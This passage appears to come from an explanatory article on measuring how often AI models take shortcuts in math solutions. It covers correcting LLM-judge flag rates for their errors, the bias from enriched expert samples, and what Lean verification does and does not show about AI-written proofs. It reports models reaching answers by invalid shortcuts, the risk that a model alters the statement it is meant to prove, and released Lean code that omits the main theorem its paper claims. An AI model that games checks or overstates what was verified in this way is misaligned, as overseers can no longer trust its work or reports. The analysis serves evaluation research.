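p = (q − f) / (d − f)

The true rate is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, all divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges.

Whether a panel's flagged rate is a lower bound depends on how common shortcuts are. Ren and colleagues say that all their flagged rates are lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 shortcuts and falsely flagged only 32 clean solutions. But if only 100 of 1,000 solutions were shortcuts, the same panel would catch about 61 of them and falsely flag about 152 of the other 900, giving a flagged rate of 21% when the true rate was 10%.

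The flagged rate understates the truth only when missed shortcuts outnumber false alarms:

(1 − d)p > f(1 − p), or p > f / (f + 1 − d)

With the panel's error rates, the threshold between overcounting and undercounting shortcuts is 0.168/(0.168 + 0.388), or about 30%. Experts labeled 35% of the sample as shortcuts, so the panel undercounted them there. If the same error rates applied everywhere, the panel would overcount shortcuts wherever the true rate was below 30%.

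| Problems | Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 2.2% | −33% |
| Contest problems | 28.3% | 26% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 46% |

The corrected rates are imprecise because dividing by d − f = 0.443 more than doubles any error in the flagged rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. Sampling error alone gives 95% intervals of roughly 14% to 37% for the contest problems and 34% to 59% for Humanity's Last Exam.

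The negative rate is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula gives one whenever the flagged rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate. The panel's false-alarm rate on textbook problems must have been much lower than 16.8%. It can't have been above 2.2% unless the panel was less likely to flag shortcuts than clean solutions. So the error rates from the expert sample don't apply to every kind of problem, and they may not apply exactly to the contest problems either.

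The judging rule also varied between models. Solutions from the three models that served as judges needed flags from both of the other judges, while solutions from the other eight models needed flags from any two of the three. The second rule is easier to meet, so Gemini's 8.2% probably looks somewhat better than it should beside Kimi-K3's 11.0%. Nobody measured the second rule's error rates, because the expert sample included only solutions from the three judge models.

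We also don't know the panel's error rates for correct answers alone. If they were the same as for the whole sample, the estimated share of shortcuts among correct answers would be 9% for GPT-5.5, 61% for GPT-4.1, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K3.

### The effect of the enriched sample

The 30% threshold is probably too high for the strongest models on hard problems, because Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that their early judge had flagged. This choice raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in the sample.

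In the sample, the early judge caught 63% of shortcuts and falsely flagged 21% of clean solutions. It flagged 36% of the sample overall, compared with about 22% of all solutions by the same three models, averaged over subjects. If we adjust for this difference, its detection rate falls to about 46% and its false-alarm rate to about 12%. It would then undercount shortcuts wherever their true rate exceeded about 18%.

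Ren and colleagues use a different correction that avoids the problem. They take the share of flagged solutions that experts confirmed, c, and the share of unflagged solutions that experts called shortcuts, m. The estimated true rate is

p = cq + m(1 − q)

Including extra flagged solutions doesn't distort c or m, because the formula weights the two groups by their size in the full set. In physics, the early judge flagged about 13% of solutions, c was 0.536 and m was 0.167. The estimate is 0.536 × 13% + 0.167 × 87%, or about 22%.

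For the three strongest models, this correction raised the rate in every subject:

| Subject | Flagged by the early judge | Ren and colleagues' corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 31% | 37% |
| Physics | 13% | 22% |
| Chemistry | 21% | 38% |

Ren and colleagues calculated these rates separately for each model and subject, using about 34 expert labels each time. Using one c and one m per subject instead gives about 33% for both mathematics and chemistry, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the estimates are still higher than the early judge's, which is good evidence that it missed many shortcuts by these models on hard problems, at least by the experts' standard.

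This correction doesn't apply to easy problems either. It can never give a rate below m when c is larger than m, and m was 14% in mathematics. The panel flagged only 0.5% of textbook mathematics solutions, but the formula would still put the true rate at about 14%. So "lower bound" is a reasonable reading for strong models on hard problems, but not in general.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

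If an argument is written as a formal proof, a computer can check whether it is valid, so no judge is needed for that question. People or models can write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check in the programming language Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check the same proof repeatedly by hand.

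Suppose the statement is that every positive number x with x² + 3x − 40 = 0 equals 5. Lean rejects a proof that only substitutes 5 into the equation, because that doesn't rule out other solutions. It accepts one that rewrites the equation as (x − 5)(x + 8) = 0 and shows that x + 8 can't be zero when x is positive. Lean accepts this second proof whether the solver derived 5 or guessed it first.

Lean therefore rejects a proof that extends a pattern from a few cases or assumes symmetry without proving it. It accepts a valid proof even if a shortcut led to it. For example, it could confirm the six-consecutive-primes answer that Ren and colleagues call a hack.

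In September 2026, an Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the model followed a 1995 account of the first human proof. The model's proof is valid, but its validity does not show that the model discovered the argument.

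In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that one of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese competition. The model might have recalled the competition solution or found its own, and Lean would accept a correct proof either way.

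Readers also need to check which statement Lean has verified. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. The mathematician's account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't confirmed the main result. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem.

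A more recent example is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have its standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted six papers in December arguing that the conjecture is false. According to a separate build report, Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

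Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests for code written by AI, partly because Lean has had a bug that could let it accept an invalid proof. The MathArena team uses a separate tool to check that a model hasn't changed the meaning of the statement it was supposed to prove.

A failed Lean proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Three small specialist models each proved at most 14% of OlymMATH's 150 formal problems in 32 attempts. For one of them, 62% of responses contained no usable code, mainly because it ran out of space. GPT-5.5 proved only 17% of MathArena's research-level statements in Lean, although it scored 98% on the USAMO with ordinary proofs. Those two sets of problems differ, but many failures probably reflect the difficulty of writing long formal proofs, and a model can fail this way without taking a shortcut.
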